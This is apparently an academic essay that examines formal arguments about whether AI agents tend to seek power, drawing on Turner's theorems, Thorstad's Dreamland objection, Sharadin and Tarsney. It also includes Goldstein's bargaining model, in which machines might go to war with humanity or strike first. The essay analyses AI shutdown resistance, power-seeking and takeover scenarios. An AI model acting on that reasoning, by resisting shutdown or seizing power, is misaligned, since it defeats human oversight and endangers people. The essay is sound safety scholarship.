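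Thorstad is right about the model. The robot in the example stays on by choosing one action over another, and the model includes no one trying to turn it off. The states and rewards don't specify whether the robot would have to deceive or overpower someone to stay on. But resistance to shutdown is a problem even in a machine with modest goals, because it puts the machine in conflict with whoever wants to turn it off. How far that conflict goes depends on how hard they try and how much the machine would lose from being shut down.

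An older theorem, from a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, deals with resources directly. In the model, the universe consists of separate regions, and an agent adds up the value of what happens in each. The agent will draw on a region it doesn't care about whenever it can get more resources out than it puts in and use them to do better elsewhere. It will also draw on a region it does care about if the gain elsewhere is greater than the most that region could matter to it. For example, if the state of a forest can change the agent's total by at most 5 units of value, and its timber would add 8 units elsewhere, the agent takes timber.

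Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds this plausible but unsurprising. The model leads to disempowerment only if the agent's goal already gives too little weight to the region where people live, and he sees no reason why designers would make that weight small.

### Dreamland

Suppose we replace the robot's shutdown state with nine harmless states in which it only counts sheep. It can stay in any of them or move between them, but it can never leave. Thorstad calls a network like this Dreamland. There are now twelve end states, and the one with the highest reward is in Dreamland in three-quarters of the permutations. Counting sheep therefore beats staying on by three to one, the same ratio by which staying on previously beat shutting down, and adding more sheep-counting states makes the ratio as large as we like.

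Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, the danger could easily be fixed by building a Dreamland and teaching machines about it. If they say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, they give up counting states, which the argument that agents avoid shutdown relied on.

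Nobody is likely to accept the easy fix. An online commenter made a similar point about physical space: a room with a few extra atoms in it has vastly more possible states than the same room without them, and we wouldn't expect a machine to prefer it for that reason. The natural reply to Thorstad is that Dreamland should count once. If the robot gives all nine states the same reward, Dreamland is best in only a quarter of the permutations, as shutdown was. But this reply depends on a judgement about which differences the robot cares about, and the same judgement applies to the workshop, the greenhouse and the library. If the robot cares only about whether it is on or off, those three rooms together also count once, and staying on is no longer best in most permutations.

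### The features that an objective mentions

Turner came to a related conclusion in later work. Designers reward features of the world, such as points scored or a solved Rubik's cube, instead of choosing a separate number for every state. If a robot gets a point for each game of chess, some permutation of its rewards makes 417 games the best result and 418 the worst, which no one would specify. Turner therefore studied the effect of permuting only the weights that an objective puts on features.

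Sometimes the tendency gets stronger. In one small grid, going left leads only to triangles, while going right leads to a circle or a star. If the agent cares only about the shape it stands on, the triangle has the highest weight in a third of the permutations, so the other two-thirds favour going right, whereas the original theorem guaranteed only half.

In another grid, agents have no general tendency to go left or right. Going left ends at (−1, −1), going right ends at (1, 1), and the reward is a weighted sum of the two coordinates. With weights of 3 and 2, the right-hand end scores 5 and the left-hand end scores −5, and swapping the weights changes neither score. With weights of −3 and −2, the agent goes left, again regardless of their order. To predict where this agent will go, we have to know whether its weights are positive, which we can't learn by counting permutations.

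Turner draws the same lesson from StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources. If the reward gives positive weight to holding any one resource at the end of the game, the system learns to gather as much of it as possible. If every weight is negative, it learns to throw its resources away, whether or not it loses the game as a result. Positive weights are probably more likely in practice, but that is because people mostly want machines to produce things, which is not part of the theorem.

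The tendency vanishes for objectives that can depend on everything the agent does and observes. Suppose that dying in a game leads to one sequence of screens and surviving leads to two. An agent that cares only about what it sees has twice as many ways to prefer survival. Now suppose the agent also cares which buttons it presses, and can still press either of two buttons after its character dies, though neither does anything. Dying then leads to two histories, the same number as surviving, so neither has an advantage. Gallow's grand worlds also allow desires about acts, but he still found a bias towards more choices. This is because taking a prize in *Take or Wait* ends the game, whereas Turner's agent has the same number of actions whatever happens.

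### Permuted goals and the agent at hand

Thorstad's remaining objection is that we learn little about an agent from the permutations of its goal. A robot whose reward function puts shutdown first will shut down, even though 18 of the 24 permutations would have kept it on. He thinks the count is best understood as a claim about luck. On this reading, a robot that accepts shutdown could easily have had one of the other goals, so if we train many robots, we should expect many of them to resist.

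Thorstad tests this on himself. He imagines that he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and that he values these acts at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to assign those values to the four acts, 6 put helping her first and 18 put a crime first, the same count as for the robot. But he could not easily have had one of those 18 sets of values, and thinking of more crimes he could commit doesn't make him more likely to commit one. He expects the same of a superintelligent machine with a fair capacity for moral learning and reasonably good, if imperfect, training.

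The comparison shows that we need more than the count to know what to expect. It doesn't show that machines are like Thorstad, whose upbringing made those values unlikely in ways we understand fairly well. Turner and colleagues say that some permutations may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. In later work, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar try to narrow the count to goals that fit how an agent behaved in training.

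The objection about permuted goals was not among the five that Thorstad listed in 2024. He kept two of those, the gap between avoiding shutdown and disempowering humanity, and the existence of easy fixes such as Dreamland. Two others are now parts of the objection about permuted goals. These were that the theorems leave out what designers would choose, and that they cover agents with little moral understanding or motivation. The fifth, the "wise fool" problem, no longer stands as a separate challenge. It was that the theorems are about machines clever enough to disempower humanity but model them with crude tools from reinforcement learning. This was the weakest of the five, since a Markov decision process describes the choices an agent faces and how it values the results, and an agent of any intelligence could face those choices.

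Turner now thinks his own paper makes a more basic and serious mistake by treating the reward function as what a trained agent wants. In training, rewards adjust the system's parameters, which strengthens some behaviours over others. The system may end up with goals that differ from the reward function, or it may not be usefully described as maximising any reward. Turner still thinks the mathematics is informative about agents that choose based on the outcomes of their decisions, such as the number of diamonds or paperclips that result.

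### Agents that don't maximise

The main defence of the theorem is that it doesn't require optimal agents. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace optimality with a much weaker condition called retargetability. It applies to decision rules with a setting that someone can change, such as a utility function or the rewards used in training. A rule is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if a permutation turns every setting favouring A into one favouring B, so at least as many settings favour B as favour A. If n different permutations do this and never produce the same setting twice, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

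They illustrate it with a version of Pac-Man in which the player can end up with a ghost, a cherry or an apple. The three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six permutations. Four different decision rules produce these results:

| Decision rule | Fruit more likely | Equally likely | Ghost more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the highest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Pick the lowest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
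| Pick at random, strongly favouring higher utilities | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Pick at random among outcomes scoring at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

A rule that always chose the ghost, whatever its setting, would not be retargetable, and the theorem would not apply to it.

Turner and Tadepalli argue that better learning algorithms tend to be more retargetable. Their example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game in which rewards are rare. An early algorithm called DQN never learned to leave the first room, so no change of rewards could send it anywhere else. A better explorer can reach nearby rooms. If it stays in the first room because a key there is worth more than a sword further on, swapping the two values makes it leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that real machines will likewise become retargetable towards outcomes that require power once they are capable enough to achieve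 them.

This answers the complaint that real systems are never optimal, which Turner and colleagues had listed as a limitation. It also weakens the wise fool problem, since the result covers many ways of making decisions. But it doesn't show that a system that tends to stay on will also tend to disempower humanity, because "seeking power" here still means moving towards the larger set of outcomes. It also makes the Dreamland example more awkward, because with nine sheep-counting states against three rooms, all four rules in the table now tend towards Dreamland, and the n-fold version of the theorem guarantees a majority of at least three to one.

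The generality of the result also suggests that it does not depend on usefulness. Turner and Tadepalli point out that a player who picks one of the three outcomes at random, ignoring their utilities, also satisfies their condition. That player gets fruit two times in three because two of the three outcomes are fruit. It has no goals that survival could serve, so its "tendency to seek power" can't be a case of instrumental convergence in Bostrom's sense.

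Turner and Tadepalli's theorem partly answers Thorstad's objection about permuted goals. If the setting is a reward that designers choose, some of its permutations describe machines that the same designers could have built by changing a few numbers, as with the key and the sword, rather than just redescribing a robot's goal. It then means something concrete to say that a harmless machine might easily have turned out otherwise. But the theorem counts every setting equally, and designers don't pick settings at random. Turner and Tadepalli accept that their results need not be worrying if a machine shares human interests, and that we would want a robot mapmaker, for instance, to protect itself from deactivation. Whether designers will find settings like that depends on how they choose rewards and what goals training produces, and the theorem covers neither.

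## Power can be useful to have and still not worth seeking

In Turner's theorems, extra options have no downside. In practice, an agent usually has to act to gain power, and acting takes time, may fail and may turn people against the agent.

Gallow therefore splits Bostrom's thesis into the claim that power, technology and resources would probably be valuable for Sia to have and the claim that it would probably be rational for her to pursue them. Bostrom treats the second as a consequence of the first, which Gallow thinks is a bad inference. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because the wealth isn't worth the time it would take and he might fail anyway. Similarly, a faster van would help Sia deliver the milk if one were already parked outside, but building one would delay the delivery.

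According to Gallow, saying that Sia "will be incentivised" to gain power blurs two claims: that power would help her, and that she has good reason to pursue it. The first is easier to show, but only the second predicts what she will do. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends at no cost, then it is valuable by definition, but so are free birthday candles, which nobody expects superintelligent machines to stockpile.

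Thorstad adds a third claim and names all three. Goal Realization is the claim that having certain things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, across a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that these agents would be likely to pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad thinks Turner's theorem fails to establish this last claim.

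Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it. The would-be billionaire is put off by the effort or the odds, but Thorstad is put off because the robbery would damage other things he values, including fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. Goal Realization considers goals one at a time, whereas Goal Pursuit is about agents, which usually have several goals.

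The amount of power matters too. Most people want a salary, far fewer would rob a bank, and very few try to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find world domination unappealing as well as unrealistic.

A machine might lack these scruples, or have them and still override them. Thorstad uses "catastrophic underweighting" for an agent that gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, and "rapid swamping" for one that can achieve enough of some other goal to outweigh that harm. Suppose a machine counts human disempowerment as a loss of a million units and each paperclip as a gain of one. It would leave people in charge if taking over produced half a million extra paperclips, but it would take over if that produced two million. A machine that counts harm to people as a loss can still be dangerous if it also has an open-ended goal, one it can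 always achieve more of.

### What it takes to promote a goal

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that the convergence claim needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. He reconstructs Bostrom's argument as follows:

1. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of its goals.
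2. Acting to acquire extreme levels of physical resources promotes almost any goal.
3. So almost any superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to acquire extreme levels of physical resources.

Sharadin accepts the first premise and denies that either leading account of promotion supports the second.

On the more familiar account, an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but it is hard to say what the act should be compared with. Suppose Artie will get a job if he emails either the head of department or the dean, and that he will email the dean if he doesn't email the head. Emailing the head guarantees him the job, so it surely promotes his goal, yet he would have been just as likely to get the job if he hadn't sent that email. Comparing an act with doing nothing also fails, because sometimes doing nothing gets someone the job.

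Sharadin's solution is to compare two specified acts. Emailing the head promotes Artie's goal compared with emailing the college president, who would turn him down, but not compared with emailing the dean.

The second premise then has to specify an alternative. Sharadin shows why this matters with a man called Brett. Almost whatever Brett wants, eating people rather than eating poison would promote it. This is no reason to avoid Brett, unless he is likely to have only those two options. Similarly, acquiring extreme resources rather than none promotes almost any goal, but a machine will rarely have to choose between those two. Sharadin suggests we could even prevent that choice from arising by guaranteeing every agent a basic income.

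Sharadin rejects the more worrying claim that acquiring extreme resources, rather than moderate ones, promotes almost any goal. If he wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now, he is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. If he wants to be middle-class, extreme wealth would defeat his purpose.

An agent that follows expected utility theory already makes this kind of comparison, since it weighs each act against every alternative. A defender of convergence can therefore accept Sharadin's account and claim that acquiring extreme resources is usually better than anything else the agent could do. But that is a much stronger claim, and the usefulness of having some resources does little to support it.

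The gum example depends on the words "right now". Having a million dollars might slightly raise the chance of getting gum, since a millionaire could pay the shopkeeper to stay open, just as Bostrom's paperclip maker can always run another check. But anyone who set out to earn a million first would not get the gum in time.

Sharadin makes the same distinction when he considers open-ended goals, such as calculating the digits of pi. He grants that more resources may always be useful to *have* for such a goal. But pursuing extreme resources is usually harder than pursuing moderate ones, and failure can leave the agent much worse off, so the pursuit may not make the agent more likely to achieve its goal. He also objects that Bostrom hasn't shown that most possible goals are open-ended. Neither point would reassure us about a machine that had an open-ended goal and could gather resources easily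 and safely.

The other leading account of promotion is based on fit rather than probability. An act promotes a goal if it makes the world more like the way the goal represents it. If Sia wants to count all the grains of sand on a beach, counting each grain promotes her goal, but seizing a power station doesn't because it leaves the count unchanged. Sharadin concludes that, on this account, acquiring extreme resources promotes a goal only if the goal itself involves extreme resources.

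This argument seems to prove too much, because catching the bus to the beach also leaves the count unchanged, and Sia clearly has an instrumental reason to catch the bus. Sharadin notes that people who hold the fit account usually add that raising the probability of success is another way to promote a goal. With that addition, the question is again whether pursuing extreme resources makes success more likely than the alternatives would.

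### How large a cost cancels the advantage

Taking control of a large computing centre would use up time that an agent could have spent on cures or proofs. The attempt may fail and leave the agent worse off. The owners may retaliate by shutting it out of other systems, and people who would have helped it or traded with it may refuse. If the agent cares about honesty or about the owners, the takeover also damages one of its own goals. Even the extra options can be a burden. Gallow points out that choosing among more options takes more effort, and that having more options than others do can cause resentment and competition.

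A simple model shows how drawbacks like these trade off against the value of having options. Suppose the value an agent places on each outcome is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely. If the agent does not acquire power, it gets one outcome. If it does, it gets the best of *m* other outcomes, and its payoff is the value of that outcome minus *c*.

With two outcomes to choose from, the calculation goes as follows:

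1. Call the value of refraining *u*. Acquiring is better if at least one of the two outcomes is worth more than *u* + *c*.
2. Each outcome falls short of *u* + *c* with probability *u* + *c*, so both fall short with probability (*u* + *c*)². The chance that at least one is good enough is therefore 1 − (*u* + *c*)².
3. If *u* is above 1 − *c*, acquiring can't win. Adding up the chances for every *u* from 0 to 1 − *c* gives the overall probability that acquiring is better:

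Probability = 2/3 − c + c³/3

For *m* outcomes, the same steps give m/(m + 1) − c + cᵐ⁺¹/(m + 1). The table shows how often acquiring power is the better choice:

| Outcomes to choose from | No cost | Cost 0.1 | Cost 0.3 | Cost 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 57% | 38% | 21% |
| 3 | 75% | 65% | 45% | 27% |
| 10 | 91% | 81% | 61% | 41% |
| 100 | 99% | 89% | 69% | 49% |

The 75 per cent figure for three outcomes with no penalty matches the robot that stayed on in 18 of 24 permutations. If staying on carried a penalty of 0.3, the robot would prefer to shut down more than half the time.

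With two outcomes, a penalty of about 0.17 for acquiring power makes acquiring and refraining equally likely to be better. More outcomes can restore the tendency to acquire power. At a penalty of 0.3, acquiring power has a 38 per cent chance of being better with two outcomes, 50 per cent with four and 61 per cent with ten. With two outcomes at this penalty, an uncertain agent whose value hypotheses were drawn this way would have a reason to ask first, since most of them would not favour acquiring power.

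If acquiring power means losing more than 0.5 in value, it is the better choice at most half the time, regardless of the number of outcomes, because no outcome in the model can be worth more than 1. For an agent with an open-ended goal, the value of an outcome may have no upper limit, and then a large enough gain can outweigh any fixed loss.

A risk of failure has the same effect as a larger loss from making the attempt. Suppose an attempt to acquire power succeeds with probability *q* and otherwise leaves the agent with the outcome it would have had anyway. The agent loses *c* either way, so the attempt is worthwhile only if success would gain it more than *c*/*q*. With two outcomes and a *c* of 0.15, acquiring power is better 52 per cent of the time if success is certain. If the attempt fails half the time, *c*/*q* rises to 0.3 and the figure drops to 38 per cent.

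### When fighting costs more than a deal

For a machine, the greatest drawback of seeking a lot of power may be a fight with the people who already have it. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein considers AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. He accepts that such systems could pursue almost any goal better with more power, and that this would bring them into conflict with people. But most conflicts don't end in war, because war destroys things that both sides want.

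Goldstein uses a standard model from political science in which two sides dispute a pot of resources worth 1. If the machines would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would destroy a share *d* of the pot, fighting is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to the machines and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to humanity. If each side is equally likely to win and war would destroy a fifth of the pot, fighting is worth 0.4 to each. Any deal that gives the machines between 0.4 and 0.6 of the pot, and humanity the rest, is better for both sides than war. The range of such deals is always as wide as the share that war would destroy. Game Theory 101's *The Algebraic Bargaining Model of War* points out that such a deal exists whenever war causes losses, whichever side is more likely to win.

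Humanity could avoid war and still lose control, however. If the machines would win nine times in ten, the deals that both sides prefer to war leave humanity with only 8 to 28 per cent of what is at stake. The losses from a war would give machines that strong a reason to bargain, but not to leave people with much power, since they could get most of what they wanted by threatening to fight.

Bargaining can also break down when the two sides disagree about who would win a war. Suppose the machines put their chance of victory at 80 per cent, while people put it at 50 per cent. If war would destroy a fifth of the resources they are bargaining over, the machines won't accept less than 64 per cent of those resources and people won't concede more than 60 per cent, so no deal is acceptable to both. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between people and AI systems. Nobody has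 fought a war of this kind before, AI capabilities are hard to measure, and both sides have an incentive to bluff. People may also dismiss the possibility of losing.

Another cause of war is that one side expects the other to grow stronger. Suppose the two sides divide a pot worth 1 today and another worth 1 next year, and a war today would settle both. Humanity would have a 90% chance of winning today but only a 10% chance next year, and war would again destroy a fifth of what was in dispute. Fighting now is worth 1.44 to humanity (0.9 × 0.8 × 2) and 0.16 to the machines (0.1 × 0.8 × 2). Both would do better under a deal that gave humanity 1.6 and the machines 0.4 over the two years.

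The machines couldn't be trusted to keep that deal. By next year, fighting would be worth 0.72 to them, so people could count on at most 0.28 of the second pot. Even if the machines gave up the whole first pot, people could expect at most 1.28 in total, which is less than the 1.44 they expect from fighting now. War can therefore be rational for humanity even when both sides agree about the odds, and the machines may anticipate this and attack first.

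Goldstein gives several reasons to expect AI systems to gain power quickly, including the prospect of self-improvement. He adds that some deals would shift the balance of power. Machines would have less to bargain with later if they agreed to an off switch, and they would become stronger if people allowed them to improve themselves a little. Either way, the side that gives way has to trust the other not to exploit the change.

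*A high-level model of AI bargaining* raises the possibility that advanced AIs bargaining with each other could make their promises credible in ways that people can't. In bargaining between AIs and people, this would help only if people could check the AI's commitment. Trade can also make peace more attractive, since each side would lose a useful partner in a war. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems property and contract rights for this reason.

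Goldstein thinks a war would be hard to limit once it started. Human enemies often hold back at boundaries both sides recognise, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. Machines may have no territory or civilians, so people would have nothing similar to spare in return. In the bargaining model, a more destructive war widens the range of deals both sides prefer to fighting, but it doesn't make either side better at keeping its promises.

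The prospect of retaliation can deter a machine from trying to gain power, especially while the machine is weak and has a lot to lose. It won't deter a machine that expects people to attack it whatever it does.

### Whether the costs shrink for a very capable agent

People have suggested to Gallow that acquiring resources and technology would be much easier for a superintelligence than it is for us. Bostrom's self-reproducing space probe is an example. The losses from conflict may shrink too. Goldstein limits his analysis to machines of roughly human-level power because he thinks these losses fall as one side becomes much stronger, and a model of bargaining doesn't apply to people who step on anthills. If machines would win a war 99 times in 100 and lose only 1 per cent of what is at stake by fighting, they would prefer war to any deal that gave humanity more than 2 per cent.

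Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs are low for Sia is assuming something about her desires. If we can't infer an agent's desires from its intelligence, we should be sceptical of such assumptions.

This answer is right about some drawbacks but not others. If the bank robbery puts Thorstad off because he cares about the people it would hurt, becoming a better robber won't make him mind the harm any less, though greater ability might help him get the money in some harmless way. The risk of failure is different. If Sia wants the resources at all, a plan that works 99 per cent of the time is better for her than an otherwise identical one that works half the time, whatever she wants them for. Likewise, she has reason to avoid retaliation that would leave her with fewer resources, whatever her goals.

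Time falls in between. A more capable agent needs fewer hours to build a data centre, but it could also do more with those hours on other work. If its task is to deliver milk, it may finish before a data centre could help.

Gallow's answer also weakens his point about costs. If we know nothing about Sia's desires, we can't assume that acquiring power is costly for her, because she might enjoy the work. Suppose the process of acquiring power is a loss of 0.3 for half of all possible agents and a gain of 0.3 for the other half. In the model with two outcomes, acquiring power is better for 38 per cent of the agents who dislike the process and 89 per cent of those who enjoy it. The average is 63 per cent, slightly below the 67 per cent for agents who don't care about the process.

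Drawbacks of this kind therefore reverse the tendency only if most agents dislike what acquiring power involves. That may well be true of machines that people build, since people usually want their tasks done promptly and without harm to anyone, and try to train machines accordingly. But this is an assumption about what machines will want, as is the assumption that these drawbacks will matter little to them. It matters most for an agent with near-absolute power, which would have little to fear from failure or retaliation and might be held back only by its own objections to what it would have to do.

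## When power can be ranked without knowing the goal

An agent's goal determines what power would cost it, and also what would count as power for it in the first place. Suppose one agent wants to find a record-breaking prime number, and another wants to settle a dispute over water between two villages. Each could have either a warehouse of computing hardware or the trust of both villages. Their chances of success might look like this:

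| Goal | With the hardware | With the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Find the prime | 90% | 20% |
| Settle the dispute | 20% | 90% |

Gallow objects that what counts as power depends on an agent's ends. For example, hardware can be worth more to one agent and trust worth more to another. He adds that if we don't know Sia's ends, we have no reason to think that more power for her means less for humanity.

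Trade makes this less of a problem. An agent that wanted to settle the dispute could rent out the hardware and use the money to hire mediators, which is why money seems useful for almost any goal. But the agent might not be able to buy the villagers' trust, and could lose what trust it had by trying.

Some comparisons of power don't depend on the goal. An agent with both the hardware and the trust can do anything an agent with only one of them can. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses such comparisons to build the most careful partial defence of convergence so far.

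### Positions and lotteries

Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a decision tree. The agent chooses the branch at some points, chance determines it at others, and every path ends in one of a finite list of outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent will do wherever it has a choice, and can include choosing at random. Each strategy produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome. A position in the tree is worth as much to the agent as the best lottery it can get from there.

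Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, though he doubts the argument that any well-optimised machine must do so. He assumes very little about what the agent wants. It can rank the final outcomes in any way, whereas the agent in Turner's theorems collects rewards step by step.

Tarsney's "random agent" has a utility function drawn from a distribution that meets three conditions. The distribution is symmetric, meaning that swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change how likely an assignment is. It is regular, meaning that it gives some probability to every region of possible utility functions, however small. And it gives no chance to the agent valuing all outcomes equally, since such an agent would have no goals. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney doesn't require the utilities of different outcomes to be independent.

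He then defines three grades of convergence for a ranking of positions. The ranking is weakly convergent if a random agent choosing between two positions is at least as likely to pick the higher-ranked one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to pick the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if the agent picks it with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

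### Keeping every option and adding more

Tarsney's first definition of power is *inclusion*. One position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. By his Proposition 1, power in this sense is strictly but not absolutely convergent. The proof works as follows:

1. The larger set contains the best lottery in the smaller set, so it is never worse.
2. Take a lottery that only the larger set contains. Because the agent can mix its strategies by tossing coins, the smaller set has no dents or holes. A theorem in geometry then guarantees that some utility function scores the extra lottery above everything in the smaller set.
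3. Any utility function close enough to that one does the same, and regularity gives this group of functions some probability.
4. In all other cases the agent is either better off with the larger set or indifferent. If it is indifferent it chooses at random, so overall it picks the larger set more than half the time.

The result isn't absolute. For example, if the agent that wants to find a prime already has the hardware, it doesn't care whether it also gets the villagers' trust, because the trust wouldn't help it find one.

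The tendency can also be tiny. Suppose one position lets an agent choose any of 99 outcomes, and another offers the same 99 plus one more. If the agent never values two outcomes equally, the extra outcome is its favourite in 1 per cent of cases. In the rest, it is indifferent between the two positions and picks the larger set half the time, so it picks the larger set in 50.5 per cent of cases overall. But if the larger set has even a minute disadvantage, every indifferent agent turns it down, and the figure falls to 1 per cent at most.

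The second definition, *interiority*, is more demanding and requires the larger set to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction. Suppose a town is going to build a hospital, a school or a park. As an adviser, an agent can raise the chance of any one of them to 50 per cent, leaving 25 per cent for each of the others. If it ran the planning office, it could raise that chance to 80 per cent, leaving 10 per cent for each of the others.

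By Proposition 2, power in this sense is absolutely convergent. Unless the agent values all three buildings equally, it would like to take the best lottery it can get as an adviser and move a little probability from a worse building to a better one. The planning office lets it do that. An agent that cares only about getting the hospital raises its chance from 50 to 80 per cent. An agent that cares only about avoiding the park cuts the park's chance from 25 to 10 per cent. If the office has no drawbacks, an agent unsure which of these aims is right has no reason to ask before taking it.

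Gallow's complaint about free birthday candles seems to apply here, since it is hardly surprising that agents like extra options when they give up nothing to get them. Tarsney accepts that the two results are elementary but thinks they support several of the more specific claims about convergence.

Survival is one of them. A dead agent can't influence anything, so it has only one lottery, which is whatever happens without it. If it survives, it can get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it can also choose others. This is somewhat idealised, because people may study an idle machine, worry about it or give it orders, so leaving it on is not quite the same as switching it off. The difference matters a great deal if Sia wants never to run again.

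Information is another. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and an agent may open one. Without any information, it has a 50 per cent chance of the prize whatever it does. If it can look inside first, it can choose any chance from zero to 100 per cent, including 50 per cent by ignoring what it saw and tossing a coin. Free information therefore never removes a lottery from the agent's options. Tarsney connects this to I. J. Good's 1966 theorem that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility.

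He is more tentative about money, energy and computing power, because assuming that they help with *every* goal requires considerable idealisation.

### Swapping the outcomes

Neither definition can compare the hardware with the trust, because each offers something that the other doesn't. Tarsney's third definition, *permuted inclusion*, ignores which outcomes an agent can bring about. One position gives at least as much power as another if some permutation of the outcomes turns every lottery in the second position into a lottery in the first. If we swap "finds the prime" with "settles the dispute", the lotteries available with the hardware become those available with the trust, and vice versa. The two assets therefore give equal power. (Turner's theorems rely on a similar relabelling.)

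Two assets give equal power in this sense if someone who has no idea what an agent wants should think the agent just as likely to prefer the hardware as the trust. A particular agent may still find one more useful than the other.

By Proposition 3, permuted inclusion is weakly convergent but not strictly so. Symmetry makes every utility function exactly as likely as its permuted versions, so a set of lotteries and its permuted copy are equally likely to contain the better option. Adding lotteries to one of them can't make it worse. But Tarsney shows that it may not make the agent any more likely to choose that set either. Put in terms of the town, his example uses three lotteries:

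| Lottery | Hospital | School | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| C | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

The agent can take A, or move to a position where it chooses between B and C. Swapping the hospital and the school turns A into B, and moving also offers C, so moving gives the agent strictly more power. But the park has the same chance in all three lotteries, so the agent's choice depends only on whether it prefers the hospital or the school. If it prefers the hospital, it takes A, and if it prefers the school, it moves and takes C. These preferences are equally likely, so the agent is as likely to take A as to move. Adding C doesn't change this, because C only benefits agents that would have moved for B anyway.

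A little more flexibility breaks the tie. Suppose an agent values the hospital at 0.51, the school at 0.50 and the park at 0. A is worth 0.422 to it and B is worth 0.420, so it chooses A. If moving to B also let it shift one percentage point from the park to the hospital, B would be worth 0.425 and the agent would move.

Tarsney's fourth definition, *permuted interiority*, requires this flexibility in every direction. He proves in Proposition 4 that power in this sense is strictly convergent. It isn't absolutely convergent, because an agent that cares only about the hospital will still take A.

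The two permuted definitions are open to Thorstad's objection about Dreamland. If each of the nine sheep-counting states is a separate outcome, Dreamland contains a relabelled copy of every outcome available in the three rooms, plus others. Inclusion and interiority avoid this problem because the robot can't get into the workshop by counting sheep.

### A tie between acts and a tendency between positions

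These results don't conflict with Gallow's even odds between any two acts, because he compares fixed lotteries, whereas Tarsney compares positions from which the agent may still have choices to make. Suppose an agent whose desires are random in both Gallow's sense and Tarsney's can have the hospital for certain, or move to a position that leads to the school or the park. If a coin toss decides between the school and the park, the agent is as likely to take the hospital as to move. If the agent can choose between them, it moves two times in three, for the same reason that Sia usually waits in *Take or Wait*.

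### How much risk more power is worth

So far the agent has gained power for free. Tarsney also considers an agent that can keep its present position or try for a more powerful one, with probability *p* of ending up with a bad outcome instead. Call the values of the three results u(less), u(more) and u(bad). Trying is worth (1 − p) × u(more) + p × u(bad), and this is greater than u(less) when:

p < (u(more) − u(less)) / (u(more) − u(bad))

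Under interiority, u(more) is always greater than u(less), so every agent will accept some risk. Under inclusion they may be equal, and an agent for which they are equal won't accept any. How much risk an agent accepts depends heavily on how well off it already is. The table shows the highest acceptable chance of failure when the more powerful position is worth 0.9:

| Value of the present position | Failure worth 0 | Failure worth 0.2 |
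|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 57% |
| 0.3 | 67% | 86% |

Agents with different goals can accept very different risks for the same promotion. Suppose the town's adviser can try to take over the planning office, and if it fails, the town is certain to build whatever the agent likes least. For an agent that values only the hospital, success would raise the chance of an outcome it values from 0.5 to 0.8, so it would accept up to a 37.5 per cent chance of failure. For an agent that dislikes only the park and values the other two equally, success would raise that chance from 0.75 to 0.9, so it would accept less than a 17 per cent chance of failure.

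In a later essay, Carlsmith similarly compares an AI's best plan for "going rogue", which means seeking power in problematic and unintended ways, with its best alternative. He considers how likely the plan is to succeed, what success and failure would be worth, and how the AI feels about what it would have to do. Tarsney's example leaves out that last consideration, which can decide whether the AI goes rogue. If the agent in the table's top left corner objected to the necessary steps by as little as 0.1, it would accept no risk.

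Carlsmith concludes that people can make an AI safer by shaping its options as well as its motives, just as societies prevent crime both by making it hard and by teaching children that it is wrong. One way to shape an AI's options is to make the peaceful alternative more attractive. A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* is more pessimistic, guessing that AIs without overwhelming superiority would value their best harmless alternatives at very close to zero because their values would hardly overlap with ours. If an AI's present position were worth 0.02, a powerful one 0.9 and failure 0, it would accept an almost 98 per cent chance of failure. The formula can't establish whether these numbers are realistic, because u(less), the value of the present position, depends on what the AI wants and what people offer it.

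### Kinds of power that can't be compared

All four of Tarsney's definitions leave some pairs of positions unranked, and his Proposition 5 shows that no ranking that covers every pair can be even weakly convergent. Giving every position a numerical score would rank every pair, so the resulting ranking could not be weakly convergent. One such score is the highest probability that the agent can give to each possible set of outcomes, averaged over all the sets.

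His proof for three outcomes compares two kinds of influence over what the town builds. An agent with a veto can rule out any one building and leave the other two with equal chances. An agent with a budget can raise the chance of any one building to 60 per cent, leaving each of the others at 20 per cent.

| Agent | Value of the veto | Value of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Happy with any building except one | 1 | 0.8 |
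| Happy with only one building | 0.5 | 0.6 |

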